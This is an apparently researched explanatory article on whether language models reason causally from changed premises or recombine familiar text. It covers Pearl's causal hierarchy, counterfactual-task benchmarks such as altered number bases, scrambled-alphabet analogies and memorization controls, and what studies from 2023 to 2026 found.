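# Separating Fluent Counterfactual Storytelling from Causal Reasoning in Language Models

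## What it means to reason from a changed premise

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some fact been different. Civil courts rely on counterfactuals when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act. A language model asked such a question can work out what the change would have led to, or it can produce the sort of text that usually accompanies such a change. Either reply may read well, and on many everyday questions both give the same answer, so good prose is weak evidence that the model worked out the consequences.

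The murder of John F. Kennedy is the standard example of the difference between two ways of reasoning from a changed premise. Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy on 22 November 1963 and probably acted alone. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is a sound inference, because Kennedy died of gunshot wounds. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" is also sound if Oswald acted alone. Both inferences start from the premise that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, but only the first assumes that Kennedy was still killed.

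In *CoBe*, a test of how well language models rewrite short stories, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use the Kennedy case to define two tasks. A = 1 means that Oswald shoots, C = 0 that nobody else does, and B = 0 that Kennedy dies, while T is the text of the story. Associational continuation draws a story from P(T | A = 0, B = 0), the stories one would expect if Oswald doesn't shoot and Kennedy dies anyway. Those stories need a second gunman, so they implicitly change the original background to explain Kennedy's death. A counterfactual rewrite draws instead from P(T<sub>A=0</sub> | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0). The terms to the right of the bar are the original facts, including the absence of a second gunman, and the subscript marks the one change the question makes to them.

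Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory behind these formulas, explains the difference in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) by how each sentence treats Kennedy's death. In the "did not" sentence, we keep the death as a known fact, while in the "had not" sentence, we roll history back and rerun it with the death left open. Philosophers call the two forms indicative and subjunctive conditionals. They credit the example to Ernest Adams, though his 1970 pair was slightly different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams compared "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" with "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today", and held that only the "hadn't" version was justified.

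The associational answer, that someone else shot Kennedy, is the right one for a detective who has just cleared Oswald. It becomes an error when the person asking wants to know what difference Oswald made.

### Structural causal models and the three rungs

Pearl's account makes "what difference it made" precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables U, which the model leaves unexplained; variables V, which it explains; one function for each explained variable; and a probability distribution over the background. Each function has the form

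v<sub>i</sub> ← f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>),

where pa<sub>i</sub> stands for the direct causes ("parents") of the variable and u<sub>i</sub> for the background factors that bear on it. The arrow runs one way only. In the Kennedy story one equation makes him die if Oswald or anyone else shoots him, and no equation makes Oswald shoot because Kennedy is dead. Once the background has definite values, the equations settle everything else.

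An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is their sum and Y their difference. Anyone who *sees* that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference is zero. But suppose the scorekeeper announces "2" whatever the dice show. This is do(X = 2), and it doesn't change the dice, so the probability that the difference is zero is still 1/6.

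Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs. Association, P(y | x), is about which things occur together, such as how much a symptom raises the chance of a disease. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is about what happens if somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Counterfactuals, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), are about how a case that has already happened would have turned out otherwise, such as whether my headache would have gone even if I hadn't taken the aspirin. Pearl's *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* places the question of whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him on this top rung. A causal model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer those on the lower rungs, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information from one rung almost always leaves questions on higher rungs undetermined.

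### Seeing a rate cut and making one

An invented central bank shows how far the two lower rungs can diverge. The economy is in a bad state with probability 0.3. The bank cuts interest rates with probability 0.9 if the economy is bad and 0.2 if it is good. In a bad economy the risk of recession is 0.5 after a cut and 0.6 without one, and in a good economy it is 0.05 after a cut and 0.10 without. A cut therefore lowers the risk in either state. Over a thousand meetings of the bank's board, the record would look like this:

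| | Bad economy | Good economy | All meetings | Recession rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank cuts | 135 recessions in 270 | 7 in 140 | 142 in 410 | 34.6% |
| Bank does not cut | 18 in 30 | 56 in 560 | 74 in 590 | 12.5% |

Recessions follow rate cuts almost three times as often as they follow decisions to do nothing, because the bank mostly cuts when trouble is already on the way. If the bank were forced to cut at every meeting, the 300 bad meetings would lead to 150 recessions and the 700 good ones to 35, a rate of 18.5%. If it were prevented from ever cutting, they would lead to 180 and 70, a rate of 25%. Cutting therefore reduces the risk of recession by 6.5 percentage points, even though the raw record makes it look dangerous.

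The calculation just made is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z).

Here x is the bank's decision, y is recession and z is the state of the economy. The observed rate comes from an expression that differs only in its weights, P(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z | x). The economy was bad at 66% of the meetings that ended in a cut, compared with 30% of all meetings. Imposing a cut gives no information about the economy, so 30% is the right weight for a bad economy when the cut is imposed.

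Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the formula from two things the intervention does not change. The economy is in a bad state as often as before, because the bank's decision does not produce that state, and recession risk depends on the decision and the economy in the same way as before. They also explain when the formula misleads. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, averaging over patients' blood pressure *after* treatment gives the wrong answer, because it removes part of the drug's effect. The bank's analyst would make the same mistake by adjusting for how much businesses borrowed after the cut. The analyst has to know how the system works to tell which variables are causes of the decision and which are effects of it, because the numbers in a table are not enough to determine this.

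Reports of emergency rate cuts tend to appear next to reports of falling output and lost jobs. A language model asked what a surprise cut would do next spring could therefore produce a fluent, gloomy paragraph that reflects the conditions that usually prompt a cut rather than the effects of the cut itself. The paragraph could even cite plausible mechanisms.

### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

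Reaching the top rung requires one more operation, and an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows what it adds. In their example, a quarter of the people with a disease are naturally resistant to it. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive.

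Among patients observed to take the drug, 74% survive, because the doctors have unknowingly picked out the resistant patients. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, which is worse than the 40% who would survive if nobody took it. For a patient who went without the drug and died, the probability that she would have survived if she had taken it is about 2%.

Pearl's procedure for reaching that last figure has three steps.

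1. *Abduction.* Use what happened to revise beliefs about the background factors. Most resistant patients got the drug, and most of those who missed it survived anyway, so among the untreated dead only about 2% were resistant, compared with 25% in the population.
2. *Action.* Make the change. Replace the equation for the doctors' prescribing with the constant "takes the drug".
3. *Prediction.* Compute what follows, with the background held as step 1 left it. The drug saves the resistant and nobody else, so about 2% would have lived.

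In the Kennedy example, the first step, abduction, is to infer from the recorded events that there was no second gunman, and perhaps also something about the president's schedule and his security that day. The second step, action, is to suppose that Oswald doesn't shoot, even if nothing in the earlier events would have stopped him. The third, prediction, is to work out how the day would have continued, with Kennedy going home. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that leaving out steps answers questions on the lower rungs of the causal ladder. Without action, the procedure answers associational questions, and without abduction, it answers interventional ones.

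Abduction is easy to neglect because it often changes little, but an example in *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows that it can change the answer to a counterfactual question. A fire needs a struck match and oxygen. Suppose one fair coin decides whether a room has oxygen and another decides whether somebody strikes a match. Forcing a match to be struck then produces fire half the time. If we know only that there is no fire, we can rule out one of the four equally likely combinations. Oxygen is present in one of the remaining three, so striking a match would have caused a fire with probability 1/3. Now suppose a single coin decides both, so that a match is struck exactly when there is oxygen. Forcing a match to be struck still produces fire half the time, but the absence of fire now means that there is no oxygen, so the probability that a match would have caused a fire is zero. The two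 cases have the same experimental result but different answers about what would have happened.

Two difficulties remain for anyone grading a model's answers. Nelson Goodman raised the first in 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) treats it as a central puzzle. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes, among other things, that there was oxygen and that the match was dry. We need a way to choose which facts to hold fixed, because we can't keep them all. One of them is that the match stayed unlit. A structural causal model keeps the background and every equation except the replaced one, and lets whatever is downstream of the change vary. But this rule is only as good as the equations, and a question in ordinary prose doesn't supply any. The second difficulty is that the answer can depend on the context. W. V. Quine's example was Julius Caesar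 in command in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, or catapults if it is about his weapons. A grader that accepts only one answer would therefore mark down some sensible replies.

The other difficulty is that holding the background fixed is a choice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops an alternative in which the causal laws stay the same and the background conditions change. "Had the thermometer shown 39 degrees, she would have had a fever" sounds reasonable on that interpretation. On Pearl's, someone has tampered with the thermometer and the patient's health is unchanged. So when a model answers a "what if" question by changing the past, it may have relied on association, or it may have answered a legitimate question that the examiner did not intend. Clear wording reduces this doubt but probably does not remove it.

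### Two accounts of what a language model does

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, an optimizer adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until the model assigns high probability to the words that actually came next in a huge body of writing. Developers usually follow this with further training that rewards good answers. The model's stored knowledge is what it learned in training. A prompt doesn't change the model's internal numbers, and it may contradict that stored knowledge. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This gives it more room to use the prompt, since it can restate the changed premise and carry intermediate results forward.

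A counterfactual question deliberately contradicts some of what a model has learned. The prompt may describe a world in which Oswald did not fire, but in nearly everything the model has learned about November 1963, he did. The model still needs that knowledge, because the prompt does not explain motorcades, rifles or vice presidents. The model has to drop one fact and its consequences while keeping the rest. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), citing experiments from 2025, reports that models often revert to real-world facts when a premise conflicts with their stored knowledge.

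Predicting the next word does not by itself limit a language model to association. Such prediction is conditioning on the text so far, and conditioning is the bottom rung, but the three rungs concern the world that the text describes, not the text itself. Writing is full of reports of experiments, explanations of machinery and other people's counterfactuals, and a system that predicts such writing well might do so by computing what causes what. Whether it does is an empirical question, and there are two rival accounts.

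On the first account, the model tracks consequences. It applies the altered premise to some internal representation of the situation's causal structure, and its answer depends on the result. This representation need not look like a list of equations. Many researchers call it a world model, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds that a useful one must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as which observations go together. On the rival account, the model recombines familiar text. It finds wording that suits the altered premise and continues as such passages usually do, so its answer is right whenever the usual continuation happens to match the consequence.

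Both accounts predict that a model will answer ordinary questions correctly. If a glass falls onto tile, "it breaks" is both the causal consequence and a familiar continuation of the story. The two accounts make different predictions when a change to the question affects one process more than the other.

If a system tracks consequences, changing names or other details that make no causal difference should not affect how well it does. If it recombines familiar text, its scores should rise and fall with how familiar the wording is. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses a pair of questions that differ only in such a detail. In the first, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. The second replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer to both is north, because Ali's turning around moves neither Chicago nor the painting.

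Suppose a premise changes a rule by adding an eighth day to the week, between Sunday and Monday, and a model is asked what day comes ten days after a Tuesday. The correct answer is Thursday, but in the ordinary week it would be Friday. If the model is tracking the change, it should answer mostly correctly, with some errors because the counting is unfamiliar. If it is recombining, it should do much worse than on the ordinary calendar, and "Friday" should be a common mistake.

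A premise can change a historical fact, as when a model is asked who would have been first to walk on the Moon if Apollo 11 had turned back before landing. If the model reasons from the premise, it will name the crew of some later mission. It may instead rely on stored knowledge and answer Neil Armstrong. A subtler failure is an answer that begins with the aborted landing but mentions Armstrong's first step three paragraphs later.

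A lower score on the changed version does not by itself favor recombination, because people who understand the calendar also slow down and make mistakes when they count in an eight-day week. The kind of mistake is more informative than the score. If "Friday" is the answer under the usual seven-day week, repeated answers of "Friday" suggest that the model is still using the old rule, while another wrong answer, such as "Wednesday", suggests a counting error. High scores can also mislead, because a variant that looks new to its author may be common in the training text.

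Studdiford and Lupyan's results also count against treating the two accounts as mutually exclusive. They gave everyday cause-and-effect problems to 142 people and 46 language models, and asked for the likelier of two completions. People averaged 71% correct. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 90%, and Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller model that the researchers scored directly on its next word, got 61% and came closest to the human pattern of mistakes. In one problem, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly, apparently because people associate stew with stoves. If being swayed by incidental content proved that a system has no causal understanding, most of the participants would have none either, though they could presumably have explained the problem correctly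 if asked to think again.

The researchers found some components in Gemma 4 12B that respond to the relation in a problem ("north of") whatever the objects are, and others that respond to the objects whatever the relation is. One model can therefore contain the machinery for both processes, and which of them decides the answer may depend on the question, the model and how much reasoning it can do before answering. The boundary between the two is also blurred. A pattern such as "things away from the heat cool down" is familiar text if it works only for coffee, but it looks more like a causal rule as it extends to stew, molten glass and substances described only in the prompt. Experiments can measure how far a given model extends such a pattern before it falls back on familiar wording.

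## Tests that change the rules of familiar tasks

The question about an eight-day week is a small version of a method that Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied to eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took tasks that language models already did well, such as adding two-digit numbers, and changed one assumption while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. A model that has only learned the usual answers to sums in base 10 should do much worse in another base.

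### One procedure, two sets of assumptions

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f<sub>w</sub>, which turns an input x into an answer under a set of assumptions w. Ordinary tests of generalization keep w fixed and try new inputs. Theirs changes w. For one addition problem,

f<sub>base 10</sub>(27 + 35) = 62, but f<sub>base 9</sub>(27 + 35) = 63.

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and its second column counts nines. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine with three left over. We write 3 and carry 1, and the next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. The procedure is the same in base 10, except that we carry at ten. The researchers drew 1,000 sums for each base, and for the unusual bases they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. A model that added in base 10 would therefore have scored zero on the unusual bases.

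Problems that change the rules of a familiar task, such as addition in base 9, are called "counterfactual tasks", which is a looser use of the word than Pearl's. When a prompt specifies base 9, the action step is already done, and the model only has to predict what follows. The model doesn't need abduction, because no past event gives evidence about hidden background factors. A model could therefore pass all of these tasks and still be unable to say whether a particular untreated patient would have survived with treatment. Failure is more informative, because a model that loses track of a stated rule during a two-digit sum will probably lose track of it in a longer problem too.

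A model may answer wrongly because it didn't understand the instruction. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed assumption. For base 9, they asked what number follows another. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 29. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right but only 23.4% of the base-9 sums when it answered directly, so misunderstanding "base 9" can't explain most of its errors.

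However, the 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the check's questions use numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20 is 21 in either base. A model that ignored the instruction would score about 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so those two models may not have applied the new base. If GPT-4 got all the easy questions right, it got about 80 of the 100 that required the new rule.

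### What the models of 2023 got right and wrong

The four models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. None was a reasoning model, and all of them are now several generations old. Wu and colleagues ran most tasks twice, once asking for the answer and once adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. These are GPT-4's scores with the step-by-step prompt, except for program writing, which the researchers tested only without it:

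| Task | Change of rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 to base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing a program | Same | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order to five other orders | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | True premises to false ones | 98.8% | 82.7% |
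| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0% | 9.0–71.0% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright to flipped or rotated | 86.0% | 47.0–52.0% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning to five others | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% |
| Recalling a note in a famous melody | C major to other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
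| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0% | 61.0% |

The other models usually did worse. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got 9.8% of the base-9 sums right, while Claude and PaLM-2 got less than 1%, although all three scored between 82% and 99% in base 10.

The compass task shows most clearly how a model can state a rule and then fail to use it. GPT-4 had to give coordinates for three objects in a room and, in the same answer, state which way north, south, east and west pointed. With the map turned by 180 degrees, it got the four directions right every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 rooms out of 100. Random placement would have been correct in about 17. The error resembles the story that begins with an aborted Moon landing and later mentions Armstrong's first step.

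GPT-4 failed differently at chess. It could always say where the knights and bishops stood after the swap, but it judged whether openings were legal barely better than chance. This doesn't look like recitation either. Every opening in the test was legal under exactly one of the two setups, so if GPT-4 had kept judging by the normal rules with its normal accuracy, it would have got only about 12% right on the altered board. It had stopped applying the old rules consistently but had not managed to apply the new ones.

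Other findings also make "reciting" too strong a word for what these models did. On most tasks they scored above chance under the changed rule. Scores under the original and changed rules also tended to rise and fall together. GPT-4 generally did better in altered tunings on the chords it handled well in standard tuning, and models that were better at a task were usually better at its variant. This correlation would be expected if both versions drew on some shared skill, although Wu and colleagues note that it need not be causal. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

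Common variants were easier than rare ones. GPT-4's best altered guitar tuning was "drop D", which many guitarists use. PaLM-2 scored 95% on a map with north and south swapped, compared with 84% on the usual map. The researchers chose a downward-pointing vertical axis as the default because most image software uses one, but several popular plotting tools point it up. Researchers must therefore partly guess which version is familiar to a given model.

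Including sixteen solved sums in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 56.5% to 86.9% in base 11, compared with 99.9% in base 10. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example can't teach a model base-8 addition from scratch, so GPT-4 presumably already had the procedure but hadn't been using it reliably.

### Are the changed tasks simply harder?

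People would also do worse in base 9, or with an eight-day week, so a lower score may only reflect difficulty. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 might be harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, that sums in base 9 run slightly longer, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Recalling a melody in a new key might also take two steps, remembering it in the usual key and then shifting it. They reply that people have the *competence* to follow a new rule, even if they perform badly under time pressure, and would succeed given enough time. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it on people. They also note that giving GPT-4 worked examples left much of the gap in place.

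Their own figures allow a better test. If the number of digits were what made an unusual base hard, then base 8 should be at least as hard as base 9, and base 16, with six extra digits, should be harder than base 11. When GPT-4 answered directly, the order was the reverse:

| Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.3% | 23.4% | 100.0% | 38.4% | 63.0% |

Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Familiarity, rather than difficulty, predicts this pattern of results. GPT-4 also made no mistakes in 1,000 base-10 sums, many of which must have involved a carry, so carrying wasn't the obstacle.

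When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's score with the step-by-step prompt fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 60.2% to 24.0% in base 8. Wu and colleagues interpret the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen most of the four-digit sums, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. It more plausibly had a well-practiced procedure that worked for base 10 and transferred badly to base 8. That would still be a failure to reason from the changed premise, but a different one from looking up a stored answer.

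Difficulty does matter on longer sums. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 9.1% in base 16 and 8.9% in base 11, so the advantage of base 16, the more familiar base, had disappeared.

Some later tests changed a task's difficulty as well as its familiarity. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, gave two early reasoning models a text version of a standard visual IQ test. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on the original puzzles to 17.0% on a new set, even though it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning on the new set. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. But the new puzzles also had longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures showed. Any of these would make the puzzles harder even for a solver that had never seen the originals.

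### Letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet

Researchers in a dispute over letter puzzles collected the human scores that Wu and colleagues lacked. The dispute began in 2023, when three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problem about as well as people, without being shown examples. Two pairs of critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the puzzles resembled the models' training text, so they scrambled the alphabet used in the puzzles.

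Suppose the new alphabet starts x, y, l, k, w, b and later contains the run j, r, q, a, h, v. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", what does "j r q a" become? The rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the new alphabet, so the answer is "j r q h". Someone using the ordinary alphabet would write "j r q b", since b follows a. In a harder version, the rule replaces the last letter with the one two places later, so the answer is "j r q v".

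Lewis and Mitchell gave similar puzzles, some of which replaced letters with other symbols, to 136 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), the people did significantly better than any of the models, and the models got significantly worse when the alphabet was permuted. Lewis and Mitchell took this decline as evidence that the models' success on the original analogies had depended on how similar those analogies were to familiar text.

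The three psychologists disagreed in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). They pointed out that their first study had included puzzles designed from scratch, including number grids that put the digits in unusual orders, and that GPT-3 had beaten people on those. They also suggested that the drop could come from poor counting. To find the letter after "a" in a scrambled alphabet, a model has to locate "a" in a list and count along from it, and language models of that period were poor at counting. A model might therefore work out the analogy correctly but miscount.

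To test this, they ran a January 2024 version of GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and execute code. They also recruited 99 people for the one-step puzzles and 97 for the two-step ones. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the people when it couldn't use code, and about as well when it could. It typically wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, though nobody had told it to, and then worked out the analogy without code. People also did worse on the two-step puzzles, which supports the general point that altering a puzzle can make it harder for people as well as models.

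The experiment doesn't isolate counting, though. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length first, and usually did. Either the code or the reasoning might have produced the improvement. A run that allowed written reasoning but no code would have separated their effects. The comparison with people is also rough, because Webb and colleagues marked the code condition by hand and used only 60 puzzles for each interval, which leaves a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points either way.

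The two explanations could also both be correct. A model that has memorized the ordinary alphabet doesn't need to count to find what follows "a", but it does when the letters are scrambled. The original score could therefore have depended on familiarity, as the critics argue, while the missing skill was counting, as Webb and colleagues argue. The reply does establish that GPT-4 could represent the changed rule, because a model that was merely continuing familiar letter strings would not be expected to write a program that looked up positions in the new alphabet.

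### Changed rules and newer models

Training models to reason has not removed the problem in small models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They had trained both on competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace a rule in some test problems with a counterfactual one. One altered problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14.

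The larger model fell from 74.8% on the ordinary test to 41.2% on the altered problems, and the smaller one from 64.2% to 36.0%. Both models could write out their working before answering. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model followed the usual order of operations instead of the new one. Bad questions probably account for little of the fall, because three doctoral students checked 50 altered problems and found about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable.

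Chen and colleagues overstate this result when they call it "definitive evidence" that the model is a pattern-matching engine. A response counted as correct only if it applied the new rule and no other, and the larger model still did this on two problems in five. The study included no comprehension check and did not measure whether the altered problems were harder. It also left out the same models before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training made them more or less rigid. Both models kept about 55% of their original score, so the larger one was no better at transferring its ability to the new rules.

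A visual test resembling Wu and colleagues' chess task suggests that reasoning at length helps somewhat. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports how well models counted the pieces in pictures of chess and Chinese chess starting positions with one piece removed or replaced. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, were each correct more than 26% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, running without extended reasoning, were each correct less than 10% of the time. Some of the errors may come from misreading the picture.

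Where in the process do models go wrong? Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided it into four stages and tested each separately. In their example, a student from a low-income family gets no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78. What would she have scored with tutoring? The model must

1. identify the relevant variables, which are tutoring (X), family income (Z), study time (M) and the exam score (Y);
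2. work out which of them affect which;
3. identify what the question changes, here tutoring; and
4. follow the change through to the new study time and the new score.

The last stage computes

Y<sub>x′</sub> = f<sub>Y</sub>(x′, f<sub>M</sub>(x′, z), z),

where x′ is the new value of X. The inner function gives the new study time, nine hours, and the outer one uses it to get the new score, 85. A model that changed the tutoring but left study time at five hours would miss part of the effect. The formula has no term for unobserved facts about this particular student, so it leaves out the abduction that Pearl's procedure requires.

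For each stage, Yang and colleagues supplied the correct answers to the earlier ones, so that one mistake would not cause another. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on eleven datasets, and presented the results at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their main measure was F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model leaves out correct items or adds wrong ones. The models mostly scored above 90 at drawing the causal links and were generally good at spotting what the question had changed. They did worse at finding intermediate variables that the text didn't mention and at following the change through to its result. On the final outcome, GPT-5 scored 88.0 for simple everyday "what if" questions and 69.4 for a code-writing dataset. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model from Meta, scored 63.5 and 39.2.

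GPT-4 showed the same weakness in 2023, when it wrote down the rotated compass directions but then misplaced the furniture. Every model in the newer study also scored lower on the final outcome than on the intermediate variable before it, as one would expect if errors accumulate along a causal chain. When Yang and colleagues ran the whole process from start to finish, tools for finding the stated variables raised GPT-5's score by about 1 to 2 points, while prompts that guided its reasoning about the unstated variables raised it by 3 to 6.

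Some of the low scores may be due to an overly strict answer key, though. In one item, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected intermediate cause is dehydration. Under one prompting method, models answered "overexertion" or "lack of training". The researchers treat these answers as overthinking, but many doctors would accept overexertion.

The 2023 gap on two-digit sums in base 9 has probably closed in the leading models. GPT-4 was already at 88% with sixteen worked examples, and a reasoning model can write out and check each carry. But none of these newer studies measures the gap on a leading model of 2026. Yang and colleagues reused the number-base problems from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, and GPT-5 scored 82.7 on the final outcome, but they give no comparable score for base 10. The eleven gaps also varied so much in size in 2023 that there is no reason to assume they would all close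 together.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, come closer to the original design. They gave base-7 and base-10 arithmetic to eight reasoning models with downloadable weights, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The problems were additions and multiplications with numbers of one to ten digits, and each model tried every problem 32 times. The repeated attempts add something that Wu and colleagues' single scores could not show. If a model solves a problem with probability A on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in K attempts is

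1 − (1 − A)<sup>K</sup>.

GPT-4 solved 38.6% of sums in base 9. If its errors were random slips and every sum were equally hard, it would solve over 99% of them at least once in ten attempts. If it instead made the same mistakes every time, because it kept carrying at ten, it would still solve only 38.6% however often it tried. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they eventually solved. Two models with the same score on a changed rule may therefore need different remedies, since repeated attempts can overcome occasional slips but not consistent use of the old rule.

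## Tests that remove or contradict what the model remembers

Changing the rules of a task makes remembered answers wrong, but it also gives the model a task it rarely saw in training. Researchers can instead keep the rules and change the material. A model that answers a question about Apollo 11 may have reasoned from the passage in its prompt, or it may have recalled the Moon landing from its training. If the passage describes an invented space program, the model has to get the answer from the passage. This kind of change is called a memorization control. It makes remembered answers useless while keeping the problem equally hard, although it is difficult to keep the difficulty the same.

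### The main controls and how they fail

A model's training text often includes published tests and their answers. Researchers have five main ways to guard against this:

| Control | What it rules out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Recalling the final answer | Larger or less round numbers make the arithmetic harder |
| New names | Relying on associations with a particular name | Other details may still identify the original, or clash with the new name |
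| Rewording | Recognizing the exact text | The new wording may be clearer or more confusing, and the old answer is still right |
| Invented entities | Using stored knowledge of the subject | The text may read oddly, and the model loses knowledge it could fairly have used |
| Material published after training ended | Having seen the test at all | The new test may differ in difficulty or recycle old problems, and later models will have seen it |

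*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that if familiar wording inflates a score, accuracy should fall as problems are reworded further from the training text. But rewording is a weak control, because a model that has memorized the gist of a problem and its answer could still recognize the problem in new words. Recent material is a stronger control, and it matters most when a model forecasts events, but it usually has no matched older version for comparison.

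Invented entities do allow a matched comparison, which is why they also appear in tests of formal causal questions. *SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs documents about real entities with parallel documents about invented ones and sets the same tasks on both. If P<sub>R</sub> is a model's score on the real documents and P<sub>S</sub> its score on the invented ones, the difference estimates how much stored knowledge contributed. In practice the difference has two parts:

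P<sub>R</sub> − P<sub>S</sub> = M + D,

where M is the benefit of stored knowledge and D is any difficulty that the rewriting added. Anyone who attributes the whole gap to memory assumes that D is zero.

### Rewritten mathematics problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made changing the names and numbers in problems a standard control. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of the set. Most models of the time scored lower on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence that the models did not really reason. However, their significance test treated each model's original score as exact, although a score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way.

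*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only 8. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers, which explained part of the effect in those 8 models. If a model sets up a problem correctly but gets a long multiplication wrong, the error is poor evidence that it was reciting from memory.

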